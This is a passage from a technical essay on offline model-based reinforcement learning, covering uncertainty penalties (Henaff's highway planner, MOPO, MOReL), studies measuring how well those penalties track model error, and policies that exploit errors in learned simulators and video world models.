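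The leak had a large effect in one experiment, where the researchers trained policies using latent variables inferred from the recordings instead of random draws. The success rate was 19.2% without latent dropout and 30.8% with it. Their explanation is that inferred latent variables come from a single drive and together account for its turns, leaving little for the actions to explain. Random draws are independent of each other, so their effects partly cancel out.

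The final policies learned with random draws, where the benefit of latent dropout is less certain. The main results show 74.8% success with latent dropout and 71.8% without, with spreads of 3.0 and 1.0 points over three training runs. A comparison in the appendix shows a wider gap, 72.1% against 63.6%. Latent dropout probably helped the driving, but it is hard to tell by how much.

### Charging for disagreement

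To deal with the black images, Henaff and colleagues added the variance of the model's predictions across dropout masks to the cost. Raw variance would make a poor penalty, because it differs with how far ahead the model is predicting, even on ordinary recorded driving. They therefore measured its mean μₜ and standard deviation σₜ on the training data for each number of steps t, and used

U = max(0, (variance − μₜ) / σₜ)

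A prediction two standard deviations more uncertain than usual for its distance into the future has a penalty of 2, and one with average or below-average uncertainty has none. If the penalty weren't clipped at zero, unusually predictable steps would have a negative penalty, which a policy could use to offset a dangerous step elsewhere in the same rollout.

The policy then minimises the sum of C + 0.5 × U over all predicted steps. Because the variance is differentiable too, the optimiser can use its gradient to change the actions so that the predictions move back towards situations like those in the training data. The gradient also passes back through earlier steps, so the policy becomes less likely to choose a turn that looks harmless now but leads somewhere unfamiliar a second later.

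The central comparison in the paper is between a policy trained without the penalty and one trained with it:

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Uncertainty | 1,081.2 | 0.4 |
| Mean distance driven | 14.9 m | 168.8 m |
| Success rate | 0% | 73.5% |

The policy that always failed had less than half the predicted cost of the one that usually succeeded. Its uncertainty was far higher, though, so ranking the two by uncertainty gives the correct order. If these figures are on the normalised scale, which the paper doesn't specify, the penalised objective is about 541 for the policy that always failed and 0.33 for the other.

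Longer rollouts also improved performance dramatically for the policies with some form of regularisation. The paper reports no such improvement for unpenalised policies. The penalty adds up uncertainty at every step, so extending the rollout forces the policy to stay near recorded driving for longer. The result is therefore compatible with the safe horizon in the previous section, where a longer horizon gives model errors more room to reverse the ranking of policies.

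### Worse than doing nothing

A test drive starts a car at its recorded position and speed, and succeeds if the car reaches the end of the road segment without hitting another car or leaving the road. Henaff and colleagues compared these methods, with averages over three runs for the trained policies:

| Method | Forward model | Mean distance (m) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drivers | none | 209.4 | 100 |
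| Constant speed and direction | none | 87.3 | 16.2 |
| Copying the driver's next action | none | 73.8 | 7.3 |
| Cost without penalty | deterministic | 11.9 | 0 |
| Cost without penalty | stochastic | 17.1 | 0 |
| Cost with uncertainty penalty | deterministic | 162.4 | 69.1 |
| Cost with uncertainty penalty | stochastic | 166.8 | 71.8 |
| Cost with uncertainty penalty | stochastic, latent dropout | 171.2 | 74.8 |
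| Matching recorded trajectories | deterministic | 157.4 | 63.7 |
| Matching recorded trajectories | stochastic | 70.0 | 4.6 |

The unpenalised policies did much worse than a policy that takes no action, which keeps the car at the speed and direction a human driver had chosen. The car could often survive for a while that way, but the policies optimised against the model steered it out of that situation.

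The deterministic rows are the cleanest test of the penalty because the two methods there differ only in the penalty, as Henaff and colleagues note. Adding it raises the success rate from zero to 69.1%, far more than chance variation between three runs could explain.

An alternative to the penalty is to train the policy to match recorded trajectories, so that the predicted states follow those of the recorded drive over many steps, with no proximity or lane cost. With the deterministic model, this policy succeeds 63.7% of the time, only about five points less than the penalised policy. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from staying near real driving over a whole rollout, with the hand-written cost adding a little. Matching needs recordings of drivers worth copying, whereas the penalty only needs a model that is uncertain where its predictions are unreliable.

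Matching fails almost completely with the stochastic model. The information leak is a likely cause, because the model's latent variables z are inferred from the recorded next state. If z already encodes the driver's turn, the prediction follows the recording whatever the policy does, and the policy learns little.

The human score is 100% by construction, because the human trajectories are the recordings and none of them contains a collision. Every other car in the test replays its recorded path and doesn't react, so if the policy brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind may run into it. Henaff and colleagues accepted this limitation because a simulator with realistic drivers would need the kind of driving policy they were trying to build. The test may therefore have caused some of the failures, but they still considered the gap to human driving large. The *pytorch-PPUU*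 notes later offered a trained agent with a success rate of 82.0%, without explaining what had improved.

### Taking the car's own motion out of the network

The 2019 network had to predict two very different things. Other drivers are hard to predict, but the controlled car's next position follows from its speed, heading and controls by school geometry. Sobal and colleagues replaced the learned prediction of the car's motion with these equations:

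x′ = x + s × uₓ × Δt

y′ = y + s × uᵧ × Δt

s′ = s + a × Δt

Here (x, y) is the car's position, s is its speed, (uₓ, uᵧ) is its heading, a is its acceleration, and Δt is 0.1 seconds. Another equation makes the heading turn in proportion to the steering command. Engineers call these equations a kinematic bicycle model. They hold as long as the car doesn't hit anything.

They tested three variants against the 2019 method. The first trains a policy as before but uses the exact equations for the car. The second uses the same models but uses gradient descent to search for a new plan at every step. The third is a *decoupled* search, which also makes the traffic prediction independent of the controlled car. The table gives failure rates in per cent, first with replayed traffic and then with two kinds of reactive traffic, in which learned policies drive the other cars.

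| Method | Replay | Traffic driven by the exact-kinematics policy | Traffic driven by the 2019 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 method | 25.2 | 9.5 | 5.7 |
| Exact kinematics, trained policy | 15.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Exact kinematics, search | 25.4 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Exact kinematics, decoupled search | 13.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

The baseline's 25.2% failure rate matches the 74.8% success rate from 2019. Using exact kinematics lowered a trained policy's failure rate in replay by ten percentage points, and the decoupled search had a slightly lower failure rate than that policy.

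In the 2019 system, every effect of an action on the cost passed through the network. If exact kinematics compute the controlled car's position instead, no sequence of actions can make the model get that position wrong. But the network still predicts the surrounding images from the new position, and the gradient still passes through the network, so a policy could in principle learn actions that make those images closer to black.

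The decoupled planner predicts images of the traffic for the whole plan before it starts searching, as if the controlled car kept its speed and direction, and holds those images fixed during the search. The equations give the car's position under each candidate plan, and the program moves the cost masks to match. Actions affect only the position and size of the masks, so no plan can turn the images black.

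The planner can still choose a gap that the network wrongly predicts, so the optimizer's curse still applies. But it can only pick from errors already in the images, because it can't produce new ones by feeding the network strange actions.

This may explain why the decoupled planner managed without an uncertainty penalty, whereas the 2019 policy failed every drive without one. But Sobal and colleagues also left the penalty out of the coupled search, where it would have made each iteration impractically slow. That planner still sends gradients through the learned images, yet it failed about as often as the 2019 policy did with a penalty. Exact kinematics may have been enough protection, or the search may have been too brief to find the worst errors, but no experiment separates these explanations. The search takes 11 gradient steps from a plan of zero actions and then replans, while the exact-kinematics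 policy trained for 70,000 steps.

It is also unclear why the decoupled planner did better than the coupled search. The decoupled planner uses a modified cost that responds directly to the car's position and speed, and Sobal and colleagues acknowledge that this change might explain the improvement.

Exact kinematics also made the results of training somewhat more consistent. Sobal and colleagues trained three versions of each planner from different random starting points and measured how much their actions differed in 1,000 recorded situations. On a scale where 1 is the overall spread of the actions, the average disagreement was 1.04 for the 2019 method, 0.88 for the policy with exact kinematics and 0.80 for the decoupled search. Even 0.80 is high enough that two versions of the same planner will often respond quite differently to the same traffic.

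### What decoupling costs

The decoupled planner can't predict how other drivers will react to it. When it evaluates a merge, the predicted car behind neither slows down nor changes lane, and may end up in the same place as the controlled car. To limit such conflicts, Sobal and colleagues kept plans to 30 steps, or three seconds. They argue that this is enough for lane keeping, which mostly repeats the same short-term task. The limit would matter more for manoeuvres that depend on negotiating with other drivers, such as forcing a way into a queue.

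Replay tests favour the decoupled planner because it assumes that other cars don't react, and in replay they don't. When the other cars can react, the policy with exact kinematics does slightly better, failing 1.0% and 1.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% and 1.7% for the decoupled planner. These differences are about as large as the reported spread between runs, so they show only that the decoupled planner loses its lead.

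Every method fails far less often in reactive traffic than in replay, which suggests that many of the replay failures happened because the other cars could not get out of the way. But the reactive drivers are learned policies from the same project, so a low failure rate among them doesn't establish that the planner would be safe among human drivers.

Assuming that other cars don't react to the controlled car can also help. In one hand-designed emergency, the controlled car was travelling between two others when the car in front braked suddenly, and only the decoupled planner stopped in time. Its assumption was correct about the car in front, which was never going to react to the car behind it. This is a single scenario, and Sobal and colleagues suggest that searching afresh may also help because a trained policy tends to be too smooth to produce an extreme response.

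Because it had to search, the decoupled planner needed about 510 milliseconds for each simulated step, compared with 1.2 milliseconds for a trained policy. Each step represents 100 milliseconds of driving, so the planner ran at roughly a fifth of real-time speed.

Separating the models does not correct the cost function. The 2019 formula penalized driving off the highway no more than crossing a lane marking, so Sobal and colleagues added an off-road term to their new methods. Adding it to the 2019 method as well barely changed replay failures, at 25.4%. In reactive traffic, failures fell from 7.3% to 2.1% with one set of drivers and from 4.8% to 3.3% with the other. The baseline figures in this comparison differ from those in their main table, without explanation. Whichever baseline figures are used, much of the apparent benefit of exact kinematics in reactive traffic comes from penalizing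 the car for leaving the road.

The incentive to drive slowly also returned. The modified cost lets gradients flow through the car's speed again, which Henaff and colleagues had prevented, and Sobal and colleagues found that their planner sometimes failed to drive forward when there were no cars behind it. A car approaching from behind raises the proximity cost of staying put, but nothing raises it when the road is empty. Sobal and colleagues therefore added a small reward for forward progress. They expect hand-written costs to be unworkable in more complex settings such as city streets and propose learning the cost instead, which would give the optimiser another network to exploit.

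## Uncertainty penalties and how they fail

In the highway experiments, charging the policy for model uncertainty raised its success rate from zero to about 74%. Two groups published general versions of this idea in 2020, for robots that learn from offline data. The usual form replaces the reward r for taking action a in state s with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

Here u estimates how wrong the forward model is at that point, and λ (lambda) sets the price of each unit of uncertainty.

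### Why the penalty can give a lower bound

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, prove that the penalised return never exceeds the true return, provided that u is at least as large as the model's error everywhere. The proof uses rollouts that begin in the model and finish in the real world. Let W₀ be a policy's expected return when every step happens in the world, W₁ its return when the model supplies the first transition and the world supplies the rest, and so on, up to a rollout entirely inside the model. Neighbouring terms in this series differ by one transition. The difference between them depends on G(s, a), which is how much more the model's predicted next state is worth than the real one, judged by the return the policy would really collect from there. Adding up the differences gives

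return in the model − return in the world = γ × (discounted sum of G over the model rollout)

The true return therefore equals what the policy would collect in the model if every reward were r − γG. Nobody can compute G, because it depends on the true value of each state, but it can be bounded. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no state is worth more than 1/(1 − γ), so a model that puts a share d of the probability on the wrong next states can overstate the value of the next state by at most d/(1 − γ). If λ = γ/(1 − γ) and u is never smaller than d, the penalty λu is at least as large as the overestimate γG.

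A planner that maximises such a bound avoids the optimizer's curse because the bound holds for every plan at once. However many plans it compares, the one it chooses will do at least as well as its penalised score. Yu and colleagues also show that the chosen policy's return is at least that of any other policy minus 2λ times the total uncertainty that the other policy encounters in the model. The factor of 2 arises because the penalty lowers the other policy's score and the model may also have underestimated that policy. The people or programs that produced the recordings encounter little uncertainty, so the learned policy should be at worst slightly inferior to them.

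The required penalty is large, however. At γ = 0.99 the formula gives λ = 99, so a model that misplaces 1% of the probability incurs a penalty of 0.99 per step, nearly the largest possible reward. Yu and colleagues also give a version that measures error as a distance, so a prediction that misses by a millimetre counts as a millimetre of error. This version requires the value of a state to change smoothly with position, which they say is generally impossible to verify. In practice they choose λ by hand and estimate u with a heuristic, so the guarantee no longer applies.

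### MOPO: a price on uncertainty

MOPO trains an ensemble of networks on the recorded transitions. Each network predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next state and reward. To generate more training data, MOPO starts from a recorded state, lets the policy act, and draws the next state from a randomly chosen network's distribution. It then reduces the reward by λ times the largest spread that any of the networks predicts. After a few steps, it starts again from another recorded state. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy on both the recorded and the generated data.

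Yu and colleagues tested the penalty's effect on four tasks with simulated robots. Two, labelled "mixed", reward the same running that the recordings show. The other two require new behavior. A two-legged "half-cheetah" that runs in the recordings is rewarded for jumping, and a four-legged "ant" that runs straight ahead in the recordings has to run at an angle of 30 degrees. The table gives average returns and their spread across runs.

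| Penalty | Half-cheetah, mixed | Walker, mixed | Half-cheetah, jump | Ant, angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 ± 429 | 1,421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 |
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 6,406 ± 35 | 1,916 ± 611 | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| Disagreement between networks | 6,449 ± 115 | 1,924 ± 752 | 3,577 ± 461 | 2,256 ± 288 |
| True model error | 6,984 ± 148 | not available | 3,819 ± 136 | not available |

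The learned penalties made no difference to the average return on the half-cheetah's familiar task. The policy without a penalty earned almost no reward on the ant's new task. The jumping result is less clear, because the unpenalised version varied enormously between runs and MBPO, the earlier algorithm that MOPO modifies, averaged 2,971 without a penalty. Penalising the model's true error, which can be measured only with a simulator, helped on the familiar task but not on the jump. Yu and colleagues also report that their ant coped with a 45-degree angle but not with 60 or 90 degrees.

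The penalty didn't always help. One dataset combined recordings of expert and mediocre behaviour by Hopper, a one-legged robot. On a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100, MOPO scored 23.7 on this dataset. MBPO, which has no penalty, scored 56.0, though its scores varied widely, and copying the recorded actions scored 111.9.

### MOReL: a state with no way out

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the model is guaranteed to misplace at most a fraction α of the probability over next states. Trying an unknown pair sends the policy to an artificial state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step. If κ equals the largest possible reward in absolute value, the policy receives the worst possible reward at every step after trying an unknown pair.

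The resulting score is an approximate lower bound on the true return. Ignoring errors about where the robot starts, it can exceed the true return by at most 2γα/(1 − γ)² when rewards lie between −1 and 1. For γ = 0.99 and α = 0.001, that is nearly 20, on a scale from −100 to 100. The score can also undervalue a good policy that would actually enter unknown territory, and the undervaluation is larger the sooner it does so. If the policy first enters after 100 steps, the undervaluation can reach 73. After 500 steps, it is at most about 1.3, because discounting gives later rewards very little weight.

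No theorem supplies the guarantee about α for a neural network, so Kidambi and colleagues train four networks, measure the largest distance between any two of their predictions for a state-action pair, and treat the pair as unknown if that distance exceeds a threshold. They compared MOReL with a planner that used the same kind of model without this protection. The unprotected planner did about as well as earlier offline methods at first, but on three of the four robots its real performance could fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement. MOReL's performance kept rising or held steady, and its score in the pessimistic model never substantially exceeded its real score.

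*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) classifies MOReL's rule as truncation and MOPO's as a negative bonus. Yu and colleagues prefer the negative bonus because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. But a large enough predicted reward can outweigh any finite penalty.

Truncating rollouts can also fail, depending on the value assigned to stopping. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that cutting off rollouts in unreliable regions, as its method does, amounts to planning with a MOReL-style halting state whose reward is zero. Stopping is a poor outcome if ordinary rewards are positive. But if a car receives a small penalty for every second of driving, a planner could raise its score by driving into an unreliable region as fast as possible.

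### Three plans and two prices

Suppose a car on a slip road is choosing between three plans, with these invented figures:

| Plan | Predicted return | Uncertainty u | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Merge into a gap | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Swerve in a way that blanks the predicted image | 20 | 6 | −20 |

With λ = 1, the penalised returns for standing still, merging and swerving are 2, 8 and 14, so the car swerves and crashes. With λ = 5 they are 2, 0 and −10, so the car stands still. It merges only if λ is between 2.5 and 4. A halting rule has the same problem with its threshold. A threshold of 4 leaves merging as the best plan, but a threshold of 7 allows the swerve and a threshold of 1 rules out the merge.

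The uncertainty estimate ranks the plans' errors correctly here, but it isn't proportional to them. The model overrates the merge by 1 and the swerve by 40, yet the swerve's uncertainty is only three times the merge's. For the penalized score to be a lower bound on the true value of all three plans, λ would have to be at least 6.7, and at that setting the planner keeps the car still. If the swerve's uncertainty had been 80, in proportion to its error, the planner would have chosen the merge for any λ from about 0.13 to 4.

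### Testing penalties against the model's real errors

Lu, Ball and colleagues measured how closely existing uncertainty penalties track a model's actual error (*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). In their transfer test, they trained models on one set of recordings from D4RL, a standard benchmark for offline learning, and evaluated them on recordings of the same robot controlled by other policies.

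Their second test used data produced by an optimiser. They trained policies inside the model for 500 rounds with no penalty, compared each policy's predicted return with its real one, and kept the five with the largest overestimates. They used these policies to generate rollouts in the model, then loaded each state and action into the physics simulator to see what should have happened next. The table shows rank correlations between penalty and squared error, where 1 means the penalty ranks the errors perfectly and 0 means it has no tendency to rank them correctly.

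| Penalty | Half-cheetah, transfer | Half-cheetah, exploited | Hopper, transfer | Hopper, exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| One network against the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

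The penalties in the first three rows perform respectably. Exploitation makes errors harder for them to detect on one robot but hardly affects detection on the other, so there is no general rule for how much a transfer test overstates how well a penalty works. The last two penalties are nearly useless on the half-cheetah, although researchers had proposed both for planning with learned models.

Ranking the errors correctly is not enough for the proof, because a lower bound depends on the size of each error. Linear correlation, which takes size into account, was lower than rank correlation. On exploited data, the linear correlation between the ensemble standard deviation and the error was 0.52 for the half-cheetah and 0.55 for Hopper, so the penalty accounted for less than a third of the variation in the error.

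Even the second test probably overstates how well the penalties work in real use, because its policies exploited the model but weren't trained with the penalty. A policy trained on r − λu gains most where the model is too optimistic and u is small, so it should end up exploiting the errors the penalty misses. Measuring this would require computing the same correlations on rollouts from policies trained with each penalty.

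### When all the networks agree

Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that every network makes. If the swerve in the example had an uncertainty of 0.5 instead of 6, it would beat the merge at every λ, and the car would stand still once λ exceeded 36.

Lu and colleagues come closest to measuring such shared mistakes. They labeled the largest model errors in Hopper and half-cheetah rollouts and tested how well each penalty detected them. For the worst 1% of errors, the ensemble standard deviation was higher at a bad step than at an ordinary one 93% of the time. Yet its average precision was only 0.25, meaning that, averaged over flagging thresholds, about a quarter of the steps it flagged were among the worst. Flagging steps at random would score about 0.01. The penalty therefore finds many serious errors, but it also flags many ordinary steps and ranks some serious errors below harmless steps.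 These figures don't show how often all the networks made the same wrong prediction.

The same experiment found that the penalties detect distance from the recordings less well than they detect model error. Lu and colleagues point to a known fault of neural networks, which can map very different inputs to nearly the same internal representation, so that an unfamiliar state looks familiar. They also see an advantage in penalties that track distance less closely, because the model has learned the correct dynamics for some states far from the recordings, and a planner that may visit those states can learn more than one that must stay close to the data.

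### When λ decides the behaviour

The evidence that the penalty's scale matters is stronger. Lu and colleagues reran MOPO on the Hopper recordings where it had done badly and got a score of 24.9. They then used an automatic search to choose the type of penalty, its weight λ, the rollout length and the number of networks. The search kept MOPO's type of penalty but raised λ to 39, compared with the 1 or 5 that MOPO's designers had tried, and lengthened the rollouts to 43 steps. The score rose to 105.8. The whole gain can't be attributed to λ, because the rollout length and the number of networks changed too, but this type of penalty can clearly work on the task.

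Across twelve combinations of robot and recordings, the best λ ranged from 0.21 to 39. Part of that range reflects differences in units, because the search also chose which penalty to use. A penalty that takes the largest value in an ensemble also tends to grow with the number of networks, so adding networks can change behaviour even if λ stays the same. Lu and colleagues found that the ensemble standard deviation and variance were much more stable as ensemble size changed.

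Trying dozens of settings is easy with a simulated robot but hard with a car, because someone has to test how well each resulting policy drives. Lu and colleagues therefore also tested a scheme that uses the same settings for every task and adjusts λ during training to keep the penalty near a fixed target. It averaged 49.0, 43% higher than MOPO with settings tuned to each task.

### Charging for randomness, and standing still

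MOPO's penalty is the spread that a network predicts, and a network learns to predict a wide spread wherever outcomes vary. In dense traffic this would charge for aleatoric uncertainty, so a merge would stay expensive even if thousands of recorded drivers had completed it. The ensemble variance has the same property in part, since it adds two quantities:

total variance = average of the networks' predicted variances + variance of their mean predictions

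Only the second term measures disagreement, which is what Henaff and colleagues tried to isolate on the highway by holding the random input fixed.

For MOPO and its relatives, this harm has been argued for but not measured. Lu and colleagues note that earlier offline work with learned models used only deterministic environments. These environments have no randomness to penalize, so a network that predicts a wide spread does so because it can't predict well. This probably explains why a measure of noise works as a measure of error in these benchmarks, and it is a reason not to expect the same in traffic.

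A planner that is penalized for everything unpredictable has an incentive to do something predictable and useless, such as standing still. This happens in the example at λ = 5, but this claim too rests only on argument here. The nearest measurement is in *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026), where a penalty weight of 1 gave a score of 77.4 for a walking robot and 13.7 for Hopper, which scored 58.1 with no penalty. Upadhyay attributes Hopper's drop to excessive pessimism but reports only the score, so Hopper may have stood still, fallen over or done something else. The penalty was also for disagreement about future reward rather than about dynamics.

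### Failing with a perfect model

Uncertainty penalties are meant to guard against model errors, but methods that use them can fail even with a perfect model. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and changed nothing else. Every penalty became zero, as intended for a model without errors, and the methods failed completely on most tasks.

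The cause is the way these planners shorten their rollouts. They stop after a few steps to keep model errors from building up, and rely on a *value network* to estimate the return after that point. Training adjusts the value of an action towards

r + γ × (estimated value of what the policy does next)

If rollouts last three steps, a state that can be reached from the recordings in three steps but no fewer appears only at the end of a rollout. The program uses the state's estimated value to update the value of the state before it, but never tries an action from it and so never corrects the estimate. Policy improvement favours whichever of these *edge-of-reach* states has the most inflated value, and the inflation spreads to the estimates for earlier states.

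Sims and colleagues found that value estimates grew exponentially during training. Exaggerated rewards in the learned model could have explained this only if they had reached about 100 million, but the model's rewards stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true ones. In a small test environment, correcting only the values at edge-of-reach states restored learning.

They conclude that the penalties had helped mostly by keeping the policy away from states at the edge of what short rollouts can reach, which they weren't designed to do. The networks also tend to disagree about those states, so penalizing disagreement discouraged the policy from going there. As models improve, disagreement shrinks and this accidental protection disappears. Their own method, RAVL, makes the value estimates pessimistic, and it still worked with the true dynamics. The result doesn't contradict MOPO's theorem,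 which assumes full-length rollouts.

Model exploitation does occur in these benchmarks, since Lu and colleagues directly observed policies whose returns the model greatly overestimated. The edge-of-reach problem also doesn't explain the black images on the highway, because that policy used no value network. But an improved benchmark score after adding a penalty is weak evidence that the penalty stopped the planner from exploiting the model. The edge-of-reach problem is also consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding that long rollouts worked well for Hopper, because longer rollouts leave fewer states out of reach.

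### Calibrating the estimate

*Conformal calibration* is one way to set the scale from data. It measures the model's errors on held-out recordings and finds the level that, say, 90% of those errors fall below. If new cases come from the same source as the held-out recordings, about 90% of their errors will also fall below that level, whatever the distribution of errors.

Upadhyay applies this to an ensemble of value networks. UNIQ measures how badly each value estimate fits the held-out transitions, takes a high quantile of these misfits, and divides the networks' disagreement by that quantile. Learning is more cautious where the resulting ratio is large. On Hopper, leaving out the division lowered the score from 59.3 to 16.1. This is thin support because it comes from a single run, and the paper's main table gives 101.6 for UNIQ on the same task. Upadhyay also tunes the penalty's weight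 separately for each task, so calibration hasn't removed the need to choose it.

Conformal guarantees rely on plans coming from the same source as the recordings, but a planner undermines this condition by selecting plans for their predicted return. In the slip-road example, calibrating on ordinary merges would show errors about half as large as u and suggest λ = 0.5. The penalty on the swerve would then be 3, although the model overrates the swerve by 40. Upadhyay describes the division as a global rescaling, not a guarantee for each state.

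### Weighing whole models

A Bayesian planner represents its uncertainty about the dynamics as a probability distribution over several candidate models. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) takes this approach without a separate penalty for disagreement between models. For each state and action, its method, PhyB, estimates the value of the next state under every model in an ensemble. It keeps the k lowest estimates and averages them with weights proportional to exp(−q/λ), where q is the estimate and λ here controls how strongly the average favours low estimates. If the three estimates kept are 10, 8 and 2, and λ is 2, the weighted average is about 2.4, compared with a plain average of 6.7.

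The advantage over penalising disagreement directly is that the planner becomes cautious only when the disagreement affects the return. If the models disagree about the exact position of a distant truck but predict the same return, the plan isn't penalised. Lin and colleagues report state-of-the-art results with fixed settings on both D4RL and stochastic tasks.

The lower bound, however, depends on the strong assumption that the true dynamics is almost certainly one of the models in the ensemble. Lin and colleagues consider this easy to satisfy with good data coverage and a large pool of models. But even an accurate network is not the true dynamics, and planners exploit models in places where coverage is poor. If all the models wrongly predict an empty road, the most pessimistic one does too. Even if the assumption is true, the bound has a slack term, λγ log k/(1 − γ). With rewards of at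 most 1, γ = 0.99, λ = 0.1 and k = 2, this term is about 7, where the largest possible return is 100.

### How much caution to build in

Some researchers have stopped estimating model uncertainty. COMBO, a 2021 method, instead makes the value estimates conservative while the policy trains in the model. According to Lu and colleagues, the case for COMBO is that networks are badly calibrated on the unfamiliar data a planner generates, and that COMBO did better than the penalty methods without relying on their uncertainty. It averaged 64.1 over the twelve benchmark tasks, against 36.7 for MOPO. Lu and colleagues doubted that this settled the matter, because better calibration, details of the code or the penalty formula could each explain the gap. When they tuned the penalty methods, the average rose to 65.2, so COMBO's lead over MOPO may be due more to MOPO's settings than to a general problem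 with uncertainty estimates.

COMBO and RAVL do not penalize model uncertainty but remain pessimistic about value. A more radical position is that a planner needs no deliberate pessimism if it averages predicted returns over plausible models, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose one of ten equally probable models predicts a return of 20 for the swerve and the other nine predict −20. The average is −16, so the planner rejects the swerve without any penalty. Smith and Winkler's result on the optimizer's curse supports this position, since expected disappointment is zero if the planner's probabilities are right. Any further caution then reduces performance, because it rejects plans that are good on average.

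Some experiments support planning without an uncertainty penalty. MOPO's penalty did not improve the half-cheetah's average return on familiar running, and Kidambi and colleagues found that an unprotected planner often matched the best earlier offline methods that didn't use a model. In UNIQ's tests on four tasks, using no penalty averaged 57.7, which was higher than any fixed nonzero weight and just below the 59.4 from choosing the weight separately for each task. Lin and colleagues favor pessimism but warn that planning for the worst model in the ensemble is too conservative.

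Three cases support the other side: the ant earned almost nothing without a penalty, the three robots performed worse as planning continued, and the highway policy never finished the road. In the first two, the planner had either a strong reason or a long opportunity to leave the recorded data, and on the highway it had both. The disagreement is therefore about Ben-Haim's objection that somebody has to supply the probabilities. If an ensemble trained on the same recordings supplies them, there is little reason to trust them away from the data.

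*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) lists adjusting the degree of conservatism as an open problem. Benchmarks rank methods by average return, so they can't be used to decide how conservative a car's policy should be. A simulated robot that falls loses part of one score, and a less conservative policy can make up the loss on the next run.

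## Policies trained inside learned simulators

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an agent trained to survive in the video game Doom without practising in the game itself. Monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs, and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player stays alive, up to 2,100, or about a minute. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded a player moving at random, trained a neural network to predict what happens next, and had the agent practise only on the predictions. The agent learned movements that stopped the predicted monsters from firing, or sometimes made a fireball vanish as it formed, but these movements have neither effect in the real game.

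One part of their simulator compresses each frame into a latent state. The other, a recurrent network, predicts the next latent state and whether the player dies. The policy is a linear function, and an evolutionary algorithm finds its weights by trying many settings and building on those that keep the player alive longest. No gradient passed through the model, unlike in the highway case, where gradients through the forward model led the policy to the black images. An optimiser can therefore find such faults from scores alone. The policy also reads the recurrent network's internal memory, which is a little like letting a player see the game engine's variables.

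Their remedy was to make the simulator more random. The recurrent network predicts a probability distribution over next states, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how widely the program samples from it. They trained agents at several temperatures and then tested them in the actual game:

| Temperature | Average survival in the model (steps) | Average survival in the game (steps) |
|---|---|---|
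| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The agents with nearly perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful, since they did no better in the game than a player that moves at random, which survives about 210 steps. Some of this failure is ordinary prediction error rather than exploitation. At a temperature of 0.10, the sampling is so narrow that the predicted monsters fail to shoot whatever the agent does. At 1.15, the simulator was harder than the game, and the agent did better in the game than in training. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version, says the extra randomness makes the model's imperfections harder to exploit. Presumably a trick that depends on one exact response from the model stops working when the response varies.

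Too much randomness also hurts, as the last row shows, and Ha and Schmidhuber could find the best temperature only by testing in the real game. Designers of uncertainty penalties have the same problem when choosing λ. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the episode under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game". Robot developers have since seen the same behaviour in much larger models.

### How a robot practises in generated video

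Many general-purpose robot controllers are now *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Most learn by copying demonstrations, which limits them to what the demonstrations cover (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *WoVR*). Reinforcement learning could take them beyond the demonstrations, but it needs many attempts, and someone has to put the objects back after each one.

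Conventional physics simulators work well for walking but much less well for handling objects. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Amigo, Khorrambakht et al., 2026) gives the examples of gravel bags, the pull-tab on a drinks can and a T-shirt that needs folding. A video model trained on a robot's own recordings needs no equations for cloth, but searching with such a model while the robot moves still takes too much computation. Even with a stripped-down version of their model, Amigo and colleagues needed at least 16 H200 GPUs to evaluate 128 candidate plans in real time. Training a policy in the model beforehand avoids this search.

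The training loop in *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is typical. It starts from recorded camera frames, and a video model generates all later frames. In each round, the policy proposes the next eight actions. The video model takes those actions, one fixed reference frame and the four latest frames, and generates eight new frames. The last four become the context for the next round. A separate reward model judges from the generated images whether the robot has completed its task.

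To update the policy, Chen and colleagues use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which compares several rollouts with each other. The advantage of a rollout, meaning how strongly the update encourages its actions, is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose seven of eight rollouts fail and score 0, while one succeeds and scores 1. The success has an advantage of about 2.5 and each failure about −0.35. If the success happened only because the video model got the physics wrong, the update most strongly reinforces the actions that produced the error.

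### Successes that happen only in the model

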